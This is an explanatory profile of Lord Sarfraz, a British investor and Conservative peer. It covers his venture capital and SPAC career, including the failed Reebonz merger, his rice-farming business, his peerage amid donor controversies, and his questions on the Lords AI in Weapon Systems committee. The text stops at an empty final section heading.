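# Lord Sarfraz: his career in investment, Conservative fundraising and the House of Lords

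## Who is Lord Sarfraz, and what did he do before politics?

Aamer Sarfraz, Lord Sarfraz (born 1981), is a British investor and Conservative politician who has sat in the House of Lords since September 2020. He spent most of the previous sixteen years in investment, working as an analyst at a London venture capital firm, a manager at a private equity group with interests in mining, and chief executive of a small Nasdaq-listed company. He also founded a business that works with rice farmers in Asia. He had served as a treasurer of the Conservative Party before Boris Johnson, then prime minister, nominated him for the Lords.

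The House of Lords is the unelected second chamber of the British Parliament. According to UK Parliament's *Coming up in the Lords* (2026), members of both chambers scrutinise the government and debate legislation. Most members of the Lords are life peers, whose children cannot inherit their seat or title. UK Parliament's *Find Members of the House of Lords* listed 797 names in September 2026. A seat need not be a full-time job. Lord Sarfraz pointed out in an interview for the British Pakistan Foundation's *Spotlight on Lord Sarfraz* that the House sits in the afternoons, which leaves the mornings free for business or anything else.

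Lord Sarfraz was born in London, spent his early years in New York and grew up in Islamabad. His website lists a BS in Management from Boston University and an MSc in Information Systems, with distinction, from the London School of Economics. It does not date either degree, but he was working in London by 2004, when he was 22 or 23. Since becoming a peer, he has also graduated from the Royal College of Defence Studies, which teaches strategy to senior officers and officials.

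### 3i, Ithmar and Electrum

The best guide to his early career is Draper Oakwood Technology Acquisition's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2017), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. He was the company's chief executive, so its biography of him is not independent. But it gives dates, which his later profiles mostly lack, and US law can make directors liable for false statements in a prospectus.

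Sarfraz's first listed job was as an analyst in 3i Group's venture capital team, from 2004 to 2005. Venture capital funds invest in young companies in exchange for a share of ownership. Many of those companies fail, so a fund depends on a few large successes, and much of the work is choosing which companies to back. 3i, whose shares trade in London, is one of the oldest private equity firms in the world. Sarfraz assessed technology companies that wanted money and worked on due diligence, which means checking a company's accounts and claims before investing. He also worked on plans to make the companies more valuable afterwards.

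He then spent about a year as business development director in the London office of Ithmar Capital Partners, a Dubai private equity fund, building a network of outside investors to invest alongside it. His later profiles omit this job, perhaps only because it was short.

Sarfraz's longest job before politics was at the Electrum Group, where he worked from 2006 to February 2014. The New York-based group invests in natural resources. Private equity usually means investing in companies whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, but Electrum has held both public and private mining companies, including NovaGold and Gabriel Resources. As a managing director of the British arm, Sarfraz looked for new investments, raised funds, found partners abroad, handled relations with governments and oversaw the management of mineral exploration projects. The House of Lords Appointments Commission's citation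 for his peerage, *Aamer Sarfraz*, credits him with leading the group's expansion across Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

On a literal reading of the prospectus, he became a managing director at 24 or 25, two years after he started as an analyst. He may have received the title later and used it for the whole period, as people do on a CV.

Two of Sarfraz's older colleagues from these years later joined the board of the company he took to Nasdaq. Roderick Perry was 3i's global head of venture capital while Sarfraz was an analyst there. Ali Erfan became a senior partner in the same 3i team in 2004 and a director of Electrum in 2007.

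### Draper Associates

Draper Associates is the Silicon Valley venture capital firm of Timothy Draper, who has backed start-ups since 1985. It invests in companies at an early stage, when they may have little more than a product and a few customers. In October 2015 Sarfraz and Draper set up the Draper Oakwood Companies, a group of investment and advisory businesses with Sarfraz as chief executive.

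His exact role at Draper Associates is unclear. In 2020 the Appointments Commission's citation called him a "Special Partner", while his website and the firm's own profile, *Lord Aamer Sarfraz*, call him a "Venture Partner". These are probably two names for the same role. A venture partner typically brings in deals or advises the firm's companies, often part-time, but is not one of the general partners who run the fund. "Special Partner" has no settled meaning. None of the three sources describes what he did there or names an investment he led.

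The title also seems fairly recent. His biography in the 2017 prospectus mentions his honorary consulship of Estonia in Pakistan but no post at Draper Associates, so he probably became a partner between then and the summer of 2020. The citation follows his title with the firm's famous investments, which include Skype, Hotmail, Tesla and Baidu, but he did not contribute to those. Microsoft bought Hotmail in 1997, and eBay bought Skype in 2005.

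### Draper Oakwood, a blank-cheque company

The evidence is much better for the company he ran himself, Draper Oakwood Technology Acquisition. It was a blank-cheque company, also known as a special purpose acquisition company or SPAC. A SPAC is a listed company with no business of its own, which raises money to merge with a private one. The private company then becomes listed without going through a flotation itself.

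Investors in a SPAC put in their money before they know what it will buy. To protect them, the cash is held in a trust account, and when the managers propose a merger, each shareholder can ask for a refund, regardless of how they voted. If the managers don't find a merger before a deadline, every investor gets a refund. The founders, or "sponsor", receive a large block of shares for almost nothing. Those shares are worthless without a merger, so the founders have a strong reason to prefer a mediocre deal to no deal.

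Draper Oakwood followed the pattern closely. Its sponsor, an investment vehicle affiliated with Sarfraz, Draper and the other directors, paid $25,000 for 1,437,500 founders' shares, or less than two cents each. The public paid $10 for a unit of one share, a right to a tenth of another and half a warrant (an option to buy more shares later at $11.50). According to Draper Oakwood Technology Acquisition's *Form 10-Q* (2017), a quarterly report to the SEC, the company raised $50 million on 19 September 2017 and another $7.5 million eight days later, which put $57.5 million in the trust. That was small for the time. SPACs raised an average of roughly $240 million each between the start of 2014 and November 2017, when almost 80 of them raised about $19 billion in total, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Special Purpose Acquisition Companies* (2018).

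Sarfraz, at 35, was chief executive, chief financial officer and a director. He was also personally liable for losses to the trust from claims by suppliers or prospective merger partners, unless they had waived their rights. Perry was executive chairman and Erfan vice-chairman. Draper was senior adviser, with no vote, though an entity of his held a quarter of the financial interest in the sponsor. The company classed Erfan and another director, Richard Atterbury, as independent, under a Nasdaq test that leaves much to the board's own judgement. SPACInsider's *Draper Oakwood Technology Acquisition, Inc* (2020) also lists both men as board members of Sarfraz's farming business.

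In its pitch to investors, the company blamed the drawbacks of ordinary flotations for the fall in the number of technology firms going public, according to Renaissance Capital's *Tech-focused SPAC Draper Oakwood Technology Acquisition files for $50 million IPO* (2017). Sarfraz and his colleagues planned to look for a venture-backed North American technology company worth more than $200 million, although the prospectus left them free to look elsewhere.

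On 4 September 2018, fifteen days before the original deadline, the company agreed to merge with Reebonz, a Singapore business that sold new and second-hand luxury handbags, shoes and watches online. The agreement, which Draper Oakwood Technology Acquisition's *Form 8-K* (2018) summarises, valued Reebonz at $252 million before subtracting its net debt. Reebonz's owners took payment in shares of the merged company and would receive up to a million more if sales and the share price hit certain targets.

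The merger closed on 19 December 2018, but holders of most of the shares took their money back. Reebonz's *Registration Statement* (2019) reports that they held 534,195 shares and received $43.96 million in all. Reebonz had by then combined every eight shares into one and restated its figures to match, so this equals about 4.27 million of the original 5.75 million shares, or 74%, at roughly $10.29 each.

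The remaining 26% of the public shares were all covered by a guarantee, so they were not a vote of confidence either. Two investors, S4 Limited and Vertex Co-Investment Fund, had bought those shares for $15 million in the week before the merger and agreed not to redeem them. In return they got extra shares and a promise that Reebonz would make up the difference if they sold for less than 110% of what they had paid. Their shares and the redeemed ones add up to every share sold to the public. The stock closed that day at $5.13, half of what the redeeming shareholders had received. Marvin (2018) wrote "Wow, this was messy" in *Draper Oakwood (DOTA) Announces Vote Results*, a commentary for the trade site SPACInsider.

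Nasdaq wrote to Reebonz the next day to warn that the company had not shown it met the exchange's standards for shareholders' equity and number of shareholders. Reebonz satisfied the exchange in May 2019, after raising $10.8 million from a new share sale, but its auditor doubted that it could stay in business. By 21 June the shares stood at $4.39, equivalent to 55 cents for one of the original $10 shares.

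The sponsor does not seem to have done well out of this either. It gave up half of its founders' shares to complete the merger, and at the June price the other half was worth about $394,000. It had paid $2.18 million for units at the flotation.

In February 2020 Nasdaq moved to expel Reebonz. The notice described in Reebonz's *Form 6-K* (2020) concerned a rule requiring publicly held shares to be worth at least $15 million, though later press reports attributed the move instead to a share price below $1. Reebonz appealed and lost. Trading stopped on 30 April, and the shares left the exchange on 13 July, according to Nasdaq's *Delisting Determination* (2020). The company went into voluntary liquidation in September 2021 with debts of about S$65 million, mostly to financial institutions, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Reebonz files for voluntary liquidation has reported liabilities of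 about sg 65m* (2021). Some customers who had sold handbags through the site were still waiting for their money.

Sarfraz and his board were responsible for the choice of Reebonz and the price, but the collapse of the retail business was mainly the work of others. Reebonz's chief executive and finance chief were to stay in charge after the merger, and Draper Oakwood had the right to name only two of the five directors. Investors who redeemed their shares lost nothing, as the structure intends, while those who bought or held shares in the merged company lost nearly everything.

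The peerage citation omits all of this. It describes Draper Oakwood as "a Nasdaq-listed investment platform" and its founder as one of the youngest people to have started a company on that exchange. The government announced his nomination on 31 July 2020, eighteen days after Nasdaq delisted the merged company.

### Better Grain and NetZeroAg

Sarfraz's other venture has lasted longer. He had founded and managed agricultural businesses since 2011, and in February 2016 he became chief executive of Better Grain, which trained smallholder rice farmers, supplied them with tools and technology, and found buyers for their crops. The business is now called NetZeroAg. It works in Pakistan through a local subsidiary, Rice Partners, as NetZeroAg's *How Pakistan's rice farmers are fighting climate change* (2026) explains.

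The new name reflects a second source of income. Flooded rice fields emit methane, a greenhouse gas, because the microbes that make it thrive in waterlogged soil. Farmers can reduce these emissions by letting their fields dry out between floodings, a method called alternate wetting and drying. A project can turn the reduction into carbon credits, which companies buy to offset their own emissions. NetZeroAg (2024) launched a programme to bring smallholders into this market in May 2024, and in December 2025 it announced the first rice methane credits from Gold Standard, a body that certifies such projects.

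The best-known figures about the business come from the 2020 citation and predate all of this. According to the citation, Better Grain worked with over 15,000 farmers, and their incomes had risen by 30% on average, their water efficiency by 25% and their crop yields by 12%. The citation also says the company provided free childcare for women working on the farms, and free medical treatment at harvest time for more than 10,000 farmers and their families.

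These numbers may be right, but there is little evidence for them. The citation includes no starting year, method or comparison with farmers outside the programme. Without that comparison, a 30% rise in income is hard to interpret, since a good harvest or a jump in the price of basmati could also produce one. There appears to be no independent evaluation of the three percentages. Gold Standard provides some outside checking, but its credits concern emissions and came five years later.

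The number of farmers is also uncertain. On his website, Lord Sarfraz now cites "tens of thousands" across Asia. For Pakistan, NetZeroAg's *International Projects* lists 1,500 farmers in the Gold Standard project and another 1,200 in "insetting" projects, where a food company pays to cut emissions within its own supply chain. The total is 2,700. The larger figures could still be true if they include everyone who has attended a training session or sold the company rice, and the citation does not define "working with" a farmer.

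## How did he become a Conservative Party treasurer and a life peer?

Sarfraz began giving money to the Conservative Party in 2018, the year of the Reebonz merger. By the December 2019 general election he was one of the party's treasurers, and in summer 2020 Boris Johnson nominated him for the Lords. Sarawak Report's *Lords Bought* (2021), an article on a campaigning website, cites unnamed colleagues who said he had joined the party only about two years before his peerage. Neither he nor the party seems to have publicly explained how he became a treasurer.

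### One of several treasurers

British parties have to raise most of their campaign money themselves. Conservative treasurers are responsible for that fundraising, and most also give large sums of their own, according to *Want a seat in the House of Lords?*, from openDemocracy's November 2021 investigation with the Sunday Times. Several people can be treasurer at once. The senior treasurer has usually sat on the party's board, and nearly everyone who has held that post in recent decades has been offered a peerage.

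Sarfraz almost certainly did not hold the senior post. On his website he calls himself "a Treasurer". Sir Mick Davis, then the party's biggest donor, was treasurer, chief executive and a board member until 24 July 2019, when he stepped down so that the new leader could choose his own team, as ConservativeHome's *Sir Mick Davis's resignation letter to Tory donors* (2019) records. Sir Ehud Sheleg, a gallery owner, was a treasurer from 2019 to 2021, including during the election. openDemocracy found that every former treasurer who had entered the Lords since 2014 had given the party at least £3 million. Sarfraz entered in 2020 and had given far less, so openDemocracy cannot have counted him as a former treasurer. Thomas, in the newspaper *Eastern Eye*, described Malik Karim, who took over in July 2021, as the first person of colour to be party treasurer. That would be wrong if Sarfraz, who is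 British Pakistani, had held the same office before him.

The official peerage list does call him "Conservative Party Treasurer", but the phrase would fit a junior treasurer as well as the senior one.

His dates as treasurer are less certain. Sarawak Report gives 2018 to 2019, other published lists give 2019 to 2020, and he mentions only that he was in the post during the 2019 election. He was probably still a treasurer when the peerage list came out in July 2020, because the list puts "former" or "lately" before most of the jobs that nominees had left, and neither word before his.

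He also advised the party leadership on "community outreach", according to a press release reported in The Express Tribune's *Queen appoints British-Pakistani Aamer Sarfraz as House of Lords member* (2020). The newspaper adds that he had written articles for the Urdu-language Jang London urging British Pakistanis to take part in mainstream politics. There is no record of what he advised the leadership to do or whether they did it.

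### The Business and Entrepreneurs' Forum

As a treasurer, Sarfraz chaired the Business and Entrepreneurs' Forum, a network of business leaders who supported the party and paid £3,000 a year to belong.

The party had a range of such groups, which openDemocracy's *Inside the elite Tory fundraising machine* examined during the 2019 campaign. The part of the article that Radio Free (2019) reposted covers eight donor clubs and their prices. Fastrack cost £300 a year, and its members, most of them under 40, could go to panel discussions and drinks receptions. The Front Bench Club cost £5,000 and offered lunches and debates with MPs. Members of the Leader's Group, the top tier, paid at least £50,000 for dinners and lunches with the party leader and other senior figures. Donors did not have to join the party itself.

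Sarfraz's forum was therefore one of the party's cheaper clubs. A hundred members would have brought in £300,000 a year, as much as six people in the Leader's Group. But these clubs also helped the party find people who might later give more. According to openDemocracy, a typical large donor started with a local drinks party and moved up over several years.

The most expensive club mattered far more to the party's finances. openDemocracy estimated that the club's members gave between 58% and 67% of the donations the party declared to the Electoral Commission, the elections regulator, in 2019. The party replied that these figures leave out small donations, which it called its bedrock. Both claims can be true because the regulator's register covers only larger gifts.

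### His own donations

Published totals for Sarfraz's own donations to the party differ. A search of the Electoral Commission's register dated August 2020 found £172,500 since 2018, but Sarawak Report put the total at £122,500 in November 2021. The later total should not be lower, so at least one is wrong or incomplete. The £50,000 difference could be a single gift that one search missed. Neither total includes any donations he may have made since November 2021.

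On either figure, he was a large donor by ordinary standards but a small one for a Conservative treasurer, having given between 4% and 6% of the £3 million that the senior treasurers had each passed. The money he raised from other people may have been worth more to the party. Sarawak Report mentions over £2 million, citing unnamed sources and the Sunday Times. That figure can't be checked against the register, which lists donors but not the fundraisers who persuaded them.

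### The 2019 Dissolution list

When Parliament dissolves before a general election, the prime minister can draw up a list of peerages and other honours, including some names from other parties. Prime ministers use these lists mainly to send departing MPs to the Lords. Johnson's list for the 2019 election came out on 31 July 2020, more than seven months after the vote. The government's notice, *Queen confers Peerages* (2020), also included a second list of political peerages, and the two lists had 36 names in total.

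The Dissolution list had 18 of those names, and The Express Tribune attributed ten of them to Johnson as Conservative leader. *Dissolution Honours* (2022), published in the London Gazette, the government's official journal, shows that 16 of the 18 had sat in the House of Commons or the Scottish Parliament, including two former chancellors, Kenneth Clarke and Philip Hammond. The exceptions were Sarfraz and Brinley Davies, a director of a pensions company for trade unions.

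The list describes Sarfraz as "Conservative Party Treasurer and Venture Partner at Draper Associates". The longer citation for his peerage covers his business career, his rice-farming company and his work with charities and universities, but does not mention his party work or donations. In 2020 he sat on the board of WWF Pakistan, the conservation council of the wild cat charity Panthera, and advisory bodies at Texas A&M University, Boston University and Wolfson College, Oxford. Oxford also had an annual lecture on Pakistan in his name. In Pakistan he had set up a free horse-riding therapy programme for children with special needs.

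The House of Lords Appointments Commission publishes this citation, but the party supplies it. Under the Commission's *Guide to completing vetting process* (2019), the party leader or chairman provides a citation for each nominee, with a biography and the reasons for the nomination. Its praise is therefore part of the party's case for him, not independent evidence of his merits. The citation omits his party work, which seems odd because the press release credited the peerage to his services to the party. Perhaps whoever wrote the citation thought that business and charity would be easier to defend.

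### What the Appointments Commission checked

Besides the citation, the party had to send the Commission a consent form and a certificate from the party chairman. The Commission's staff consult five departments and agencies about every nominee, and they used the biography and an internet search to decide which others to ask. The House of Lords Appointments Commission's *Letter to party leaders* (2022) lists the police, the tax authority and the Electoral Commission among the bodies it checks with.

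These checks are about propriety, meaning that a nominee should be in good standing with the community and with regulators, and that nothing in their past should be likely to bring the House into disrepute. The party leader judges whether the person would make a good legislator. This was still so in January 2026, when the Commission's chair reminded party leaders in *Information provided for vetting* (2026) that suitability lay outside its remit.

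The House of Lords Appointments Commission applies an extra test to donors by asking whether they would have been credible nominees without giving any money. According to its *Guidance on political donations* (2022), members may expect larger donations to come with strong evidence of useful work for the party. The sums that count as high are blacked out in the published copy. Sarfraz should not have found this test hard to pass, since he was a working treasurer and his donations were modest by the party's standards, but the Commission has not published its reasoning on him.

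The Commission only advises, so the prime minister can ignore it. Johnson became the first to do so in December 2020, when he gave a peerage to Peter Cruddas, a former treasurer who had donated more than £3.5 million. The Commission had recommended against it, reportedly because of a 2012 "cash for access" affair, according to PoliticsHome's *Boris Johnson Overrules House Of Lords Watchdog To Hand Peerage*. Sarfraz had entered the Lords three months earlier, so if Cruddas was the first case, the Commission cannot have advised against Sarfraz. It found no bar on grounds of propriety, which is a real check on his record but well short of an endorsement.

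### Entering the Lords

Sarfraz became a peer on 8 September 2020, with the title Baron Sarfraz, of Kensington in the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea. He was 38, and by his own account the third-youngest member of either House to hold a peerage. He took his seat on 28 September and gave his maiden speech on 19 October. When Johnson nominated him, he had thanked the prime minister, promised to support his "agenda and vision", and said that he wanted to improve relations between Britain and Pakistan.

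### The row over the 2020 lists

Critics attacked the July lists as soon as they came out. PoliticsHome's *Boris Johnson sparks 'cronyism' row after awarding peerages to senior party donors* singled out the prime minister's brother Jo, his adviser Eddie Lister and the donor Michael Spencer. The Electoral Reform Society's *Position on August 2020 Lords Appointments* criticised the new peers' narrow range of backgrounds. By the society's count, 21 of the 36, or 58%, had come mainly from elected politics, compared with 28% of existing members. The society campaigns for an elected chamber, so it would have objected to almost any list.

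Johnson's spokesperson agreed that the size of the Lords "needs addressing", but said that retirements had left gaps in its expertise, and defended the unusually long Dissolution list as part of an old convention of rewarding public and political service, according to PoliticsHome's *Number 10 says size of the Lords needs addressing*. The point about expertise does not fit a list of mostly former MPs very well, but it is a better fit for Sarfraz, who brought experience of venture capital and farming.

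### Peerages for donors and treasurers

The argument about donors intensified in November 2021, when the Sunday Times article *New Tory sleaze row as donors who pay £3m get seats* (Calvert, Arbuthnott and Calver, 2021) reported that 15 of the party's last 16 main treasurers had been offered a seat in the House of Lords. One of them, Davis, turned it down. Since 2010, 22 of the party's biggest donors, who had given £54 million between them, had become peers. Labour had ennobled two donors over the same period and the Liberal Democrats five. A former Conservative chairman told the paper: "once you pay your £3 million, you get your peerage."

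openDemocracy and Ben Parker of Brunel University also calculated the odds that so many big donors would reach the Lords by chance. They compared it to winning the National Lottery jackpot 12 times in a row, or five times if prime ministers drew only on party members. This rules out coincidence, but it does not show that money was the reason. Large donors are often prominent in business and active in the party, and prime ministers look for peers among such people anyway. The Commission's question, whether the person would have been credible without the donations, is a better one. It is also much harder to answer from outside.

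Later counts show that the pattern depends on a few very rich people. Transparency International UK, an anti-corruption group, found that 68 of the 284 people whom parties nominated between 2013 and 2023 were donors. Twelve of them had given 92% of the money. In *One in 10 Tory peers have given more than £100,000 to party*, Mason (2022) counted 27 such donors among 274 Conservative peers. Either published total for Sarfraz would also put him above £100,000, but far below the donors who caused most of the concern.

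Selling a peerage is a crime, but the state has enforced that law only once, in 1933. After an investigation of Labour's fundraising in 2006–07, prosecutors concluded that a prosecution would need direct evidence of an agreement. Donating in the hope of an honour is not an offence, and neither is a party rewarding a donor with one. openDemocracy found no evidence of an agreement in any of the cases it studied, and the peers who replied denied any link.

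The Conservatives answered that political giving should not disqualify successful business people and philanthropists from the Lords. Anne-Marie Trevelyan, then trade secretary, said the House needed a "rich mix" of experience (PoliticsHome, *Minister Says House Of Lords Needs A "Rich Mix" Of Peers*). The argument is reasonable, but few critics wanted to ban donors. They objected that donors seemed much more likely to become peers than equally accomplished people who had not given money.

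Neither of the two main articles from the joint investigation names Sarfraz. Sarawak Report named him a week later. It asked why Johnson had chosen someone so young, with a short record in the party and fairly small donations, and speculated that the reason was money Sarfraz had raised from others, possibly abroad. It produced no evidence of an improper donation or a bargain. Its unnamed sources said he had been a successful fundraiser, but fundraising was his job. He declined to comment to the site. He gave money, then raised money, then became a peer, but the same would be true of a treasurer whom Johnson had chosen entirely on merit.

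## What has he done in the House of Lords, and what has he said about AI?

Lord Sarfraz has been a backbencher throughout his time in the Lords, with no ministerial job. Much of his work on AI there has been on a select committee, a small group of members who question witnesses on a subject and publish a report. Ministers must reply to these reports but can reject the recommendations.

UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page for him lists three committees, one of which he joined twice.

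| Committee | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology | 28 January 2021 | 28 April 2022 |
| AI in Weapon Systems | 30 March 2023 | 23 November 2023 |
| National Security Strategy (first term) | 12 June 2023 | 30 May 2024 |
| National Security Strategy (second term) | 5 September 2024 | 27 January 2026 |

While he was on the Science and Technology Committee, it reported on batteries and on using forests, peatland and farmland to absorb carbon. The second subject was close to his farming business. On the joint National Security Strategy committee, MPs and peers examine the government's security policy. His first term ended when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election, and his second ended when another member replaced him.

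From January 2022 to July 2024 he was also the prime minister's trade envoy to Singapore. Trade envoys are unpaid parliamentarians who promote British business in a particular country. He already had some experience of Singapore, where the luxury-goods seller Reebonz was based. His course at the Royal College of Defence Studies is more relevant to the security work he took up in 2023 than to the envoy role.

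### Votes and other business

As of June 2026, UK Parliament's *Voting record* page listed 430 votes by Lord Sarfraz, the latest on 10 February. He cast his 20 most recent votes on eight days, and 14 of those votes were in July 2025. Of the 20, he was on the winning side 12 times and the losing side seven times, and the other vote was a 198–198 tie.

Peers vote "content" for a proposal and "not content" against it. Fifteen of the 20 votes concerned Labour's Employment Rights Bill and Renters' Rights Bill, and he voted "content" in all but one of those. Peers mostly vote on amendments, and an opposition peer who votes "content" is usually trying to change what the government wants, so his votes don't show that he supported the bills.

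On 22 July 2025 Lord Sarfraz helped to defeat, by 267 votes to 155, an attempt to block new rules letting investors owned by foreign states hold up to 15% of a British newspaper. His vote may reflect an older interest, as he belonged to Parliament's informal group on sovereign wealth funds in 2021.

Early on, at least, he was a loyal Conservative. In January 2022, Parallel Parliament's *Lord Sarfraz* page recorded 163 votes by him so far that session, none against the majority of his party. It also listed one written question, from July 2021, in which he asked what the government was doing about the mental and physical well-being of security guards. The minister replied that this was up to their employers.

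In the chamber he has spoken on economic subjects including digital currency, the UK Infrastructure Bank, lending by the International Monetary Fund and alternative proteins (substitutes for conventional meat). In July 2025 he spoke about arrests for online speech and, the next day, about the Strategic Defence Review, a plan for the armed forces. He welcomed the review and told the House "I read the whole document", according to the tracking site Bridgehead Communications.

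### The inquiry into AI in weapons

Lord Sarfraz joined the Lords' AI in Weapon Systems Committee two months after its inquiry began. The Lords set up the committee for that single inquiry, which ran from 1 February to 23 November 2023, according to UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023). Lord Lisvane, a former clerk of the House of Commons, chaired it. The members included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces.

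The inquiry was mainly about autonomous weapons, which have no internationally agreed definition. The American definition covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. One example is Phalanx, a gun on Royal Navy ships that shoots down incoming missiles. Once the crew turn it on, it finds and fires at targets by itself, because a person would be too slow.

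James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 7 September 2023 that Phalanx was not "fully autonomous", because its designers had set strict limits on what it could attack and a commander decided when to use it (*Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023). He said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to have any. But Phalanx does seem to be an autonomous weapon by the American definition, so the government's promise covers fewer weapons than a newspaper reader might think.

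### What he asked the witnesses

Lord Sarfraz asked witnesses similar questions in at least three sessions. He wanted to know about the data the weapons would learn from, the companies that would supply them, and whether the Ministry of Defence had people who understood the technology.

The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee held another of the sessions published as *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) on 20 April 2023. Lord Sarfraz declared that he was a venture capital investor and an adviser to C3.ai, an American company that sells AI software. He began his questions by suggesting that some kinds of data, such as satellite images and weather readings, would be accurate and unbiased, and asked where the risk of bad data lay.

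Courtney Bowman, of the data company Palantir, disagreed with the premise, arguing that "no data is unbiased" because every sensor records only part of the world. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Smyes later gave the committee an example. If most of an army's pictures of an enemy tank come from Europe, a system trained on them may learn to spot the tank against dark green countryside but miss it in a desert. The collection is biased even though each picture is accurate. Engineers can fill some of the gaps with artificial images, though the general accepted that they could never remove bias completely.

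Lord Sarfraz also asked whether anyone audited such data, or should. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, did not know whether anyone did and doubted that auditing would work. He said that people disagree about what counts as fair, and that armies are always looking for ways to surprise each other, so they cannot know in advance what data they will need. Keith Dear, of the technology company Fujitsu, was more hopeful and named several tools that already check data for bias, but he did not think they could replace human judgement.

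His last question on the subject was which data should cause the most concern. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe answered that it was data about people. A weapon that has to judge from faces in a crowded city whether people are a threat has many more chances to make a mistake of this kind than a ship firing at a missile over open water.

On 29 June another witness, Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, used Lord Sarfraz as an example. She pointed out that people have to label the data before a system can learn from it. According to the committee's transcript, she said that if she and Lord Sarfraz each did the labelling, her 80% accuracy and his might not be the same thing.

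When he asked about suppliers, he began with the jet packs that Royal Marines had tried out, which came from a young company. He worried that large technology companies would dominate military AI, and that the ministry would then find it too expensive to switch between them. Bowman, who works for one of those companies, recommended open standards that let customers move their data between systems. Black said the ministry has much less influence over a multinational technology company than over a traditional arms maker, because its budget is tiny next to the technology company's revenues. Dear blamed the ministry's own habits, saying that it bought "yesterday's technology tomorrow".

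These were sensible questions, and later evidence supported the worry about slow buying. Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second most senior official, said that signing a contract used to take about 240 days and that a new process had cut this to 120 on average. Venture capital investors would also gain if young companies won more defence contracts. Lord Sarfraz had declared that interest in the same session, as the rules require.

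On 11 May, Lord Sarfraz asked the military historian Sir Lawrence Freedman how much expertise the ministry needed of its own, given that private companies could tempt technologists away with high pay, home working, "bean bags, sleep pods, granola dispensers and so on". According to the committee's transcript, Freedman suggested looking at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which seemed to pay more than the rest of government and made people feel that their work mattered. He thought the ministry would have to leave much of the development to companies, but would still need good people of its own, or it could end up paying companies for work they would have done anyway.

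In September, Lincoln said that the ministry might pay AI staff half of what they could earn elsewhere, or less, even though a new scheme added about 10% to some salaries.

Lord Sarfraz came closest to making an argument of his own in a question on 8 June. Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a former chief scientific adviser at the ministry, had told the committee that AI was overhyped and was basically applied statistics. Lord Sarfraz replied, according to the transcript, that the hype had led many more people to work on open-source AI, whose code anyone can use and alter. He said some of the cleverest would never pass security vetting, and asked Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser, how the government could work with them.

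Sedwill said that vetting had been one obstacle, and that some of the best people had also refused defence work on ethical grounds. He suspected that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed some minds. He also thought that only a small part of the work needed strict vetting, because most military AI would start from civilian software.

Lord Sarfraz did not ask in any of these exchanges whether autonomous weapons should be legal. Other members did press witnesses on the broader dangers of AI. In the April session, Lord Fairfax asked about an open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development, and two witnesses dismissed the idea as unrealistic. Lord Sarfraz seems to have assumed that Britain would buy military AI, and to have wanted it to buy well. But his questions don't necessarily show what he believed, and committee members often divide up subjects among themselves.

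### "Proceed with Caution" and the government's reply

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. Lord Houghton had put the phrase to witnesses in June, when he argued that Britain should develop these weapons gradually and keep them under human control.

The committee asked the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. Officials had argued that a narrow one would soon be out of date and could get in the way of international talks. According to *Aspiration vs reality*, UK Parliament's summary of the report, the committee thought a lasting definition was possible. It wanted separate definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, since a weapon may, for example, steer itself while a person decides whether to fire.

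It also wanted meaningful human control at every stage of a weapon's life, and an international ban on the use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. It found the ministry much worse at buying software and data than at buying ships and tanks, and told it to improve. That recommendation matches Lord Sarfraz's questions fairly closely, but several other members had asked about the same thing. The report is the whole committee's work, so it is poor evidence of his own views on definitions or nuclear weapons.

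The government welcomed the report in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (February 2024). It agreed that people must stay responsible for the use of weapons but would not adopt a definition. It also maintained, as Cartlidge had told the committee, that existing humanitarian law, which governs how armies may fight, was the best way to regulate these weapons.

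In 2026 the Labour government still appears to rely on existing law and human involvement suited to the circumstances, rather than a new treaty. It also wants the armed forces to use many more autonomous systems, as the Strategic Defence Review recommended in June 2025.

### Robots and digital residents

Lord Sarfraz gave his own views at more length on 11 December 2025, in a debate on *The UK's Demographic Future* (2025), a fellow Conservative's report about Britain's population. On his website, Sarfraz (2025) calls the speech *Preparing for the Age of Robots*, although only about a third of it is about robots.

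He began with immigration, arguing that Britain needs highly skilled people but that every other country is competing for them too, some with visas or even citizenship for investors. He said many of these people could contribute to the British economy without living in Britain. He proposed a "digital residency" programme that would let people abroad set up a British company, open a bank account, use the commercial courts, bid for contracts and pay tax on their British income. Digital residents would put no strain on public services, and the most successful could be offered a way to move to Britain.

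The model was Estonia, which has run such a programme since 2014. He knows the country, having been its honorary consul in Pakistan.

The idea is attractive, but Britain already offers much of it. Foreigners can set up a British company without living in the country, and they regularly use London's commercial courts. A bank account is much harder to get from abroad, so a new scheme would probably help most with that. But banks would still have to check for money laundering, and he did not say how they would do this for customers they had never met.

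He also wanted a one-year visa for "digital nomads", people who travel while working online. Britain already lets visitors do some remote work for an employer abroad, but not as the main purpose of their trip.

He then said he expected robots to pick strawberries in Kent and build cars in the West Midlands, and urged other peers not to be suspicious of them. "Robots are nice", he said, adding that they do not need housing, GP appointments or visas for their families, and that so far they had not willingly committed any crimes.

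Along with the jokes, he made a serious argument that automation helps high-wage countries, which struggle to compete with cheaper ones in manufacturing, by reducing the labour a factory needs. He pointed to new investment in factories across Europe and the United States, and thought much of it would not have happened without automation. On this view, robots save manufacturing and also create local jobs in maintaining, operating and renting out the machines.

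This is plausible, but he gave no figures, and saving an industry does not necessarily save the jobs in it. A car plant that would otherwise have closed may survive by using robots and keeping only a quarter of its workers. That is better than losing the plant, but the other three-quarters still need new jobs, and he did not discuss them. The case is stronger for fruit picking, because British farms already depend heavily on seasonal workers from abroad.

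The speech was about robotics and did not mention AI by name. He has raised AI and computing more directly in questions to ministers. In July 2025 he asked about the effects of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code) in different regions, and in April 2026 he asked about the government's cyber security.

### Regulation and catastrophic risk

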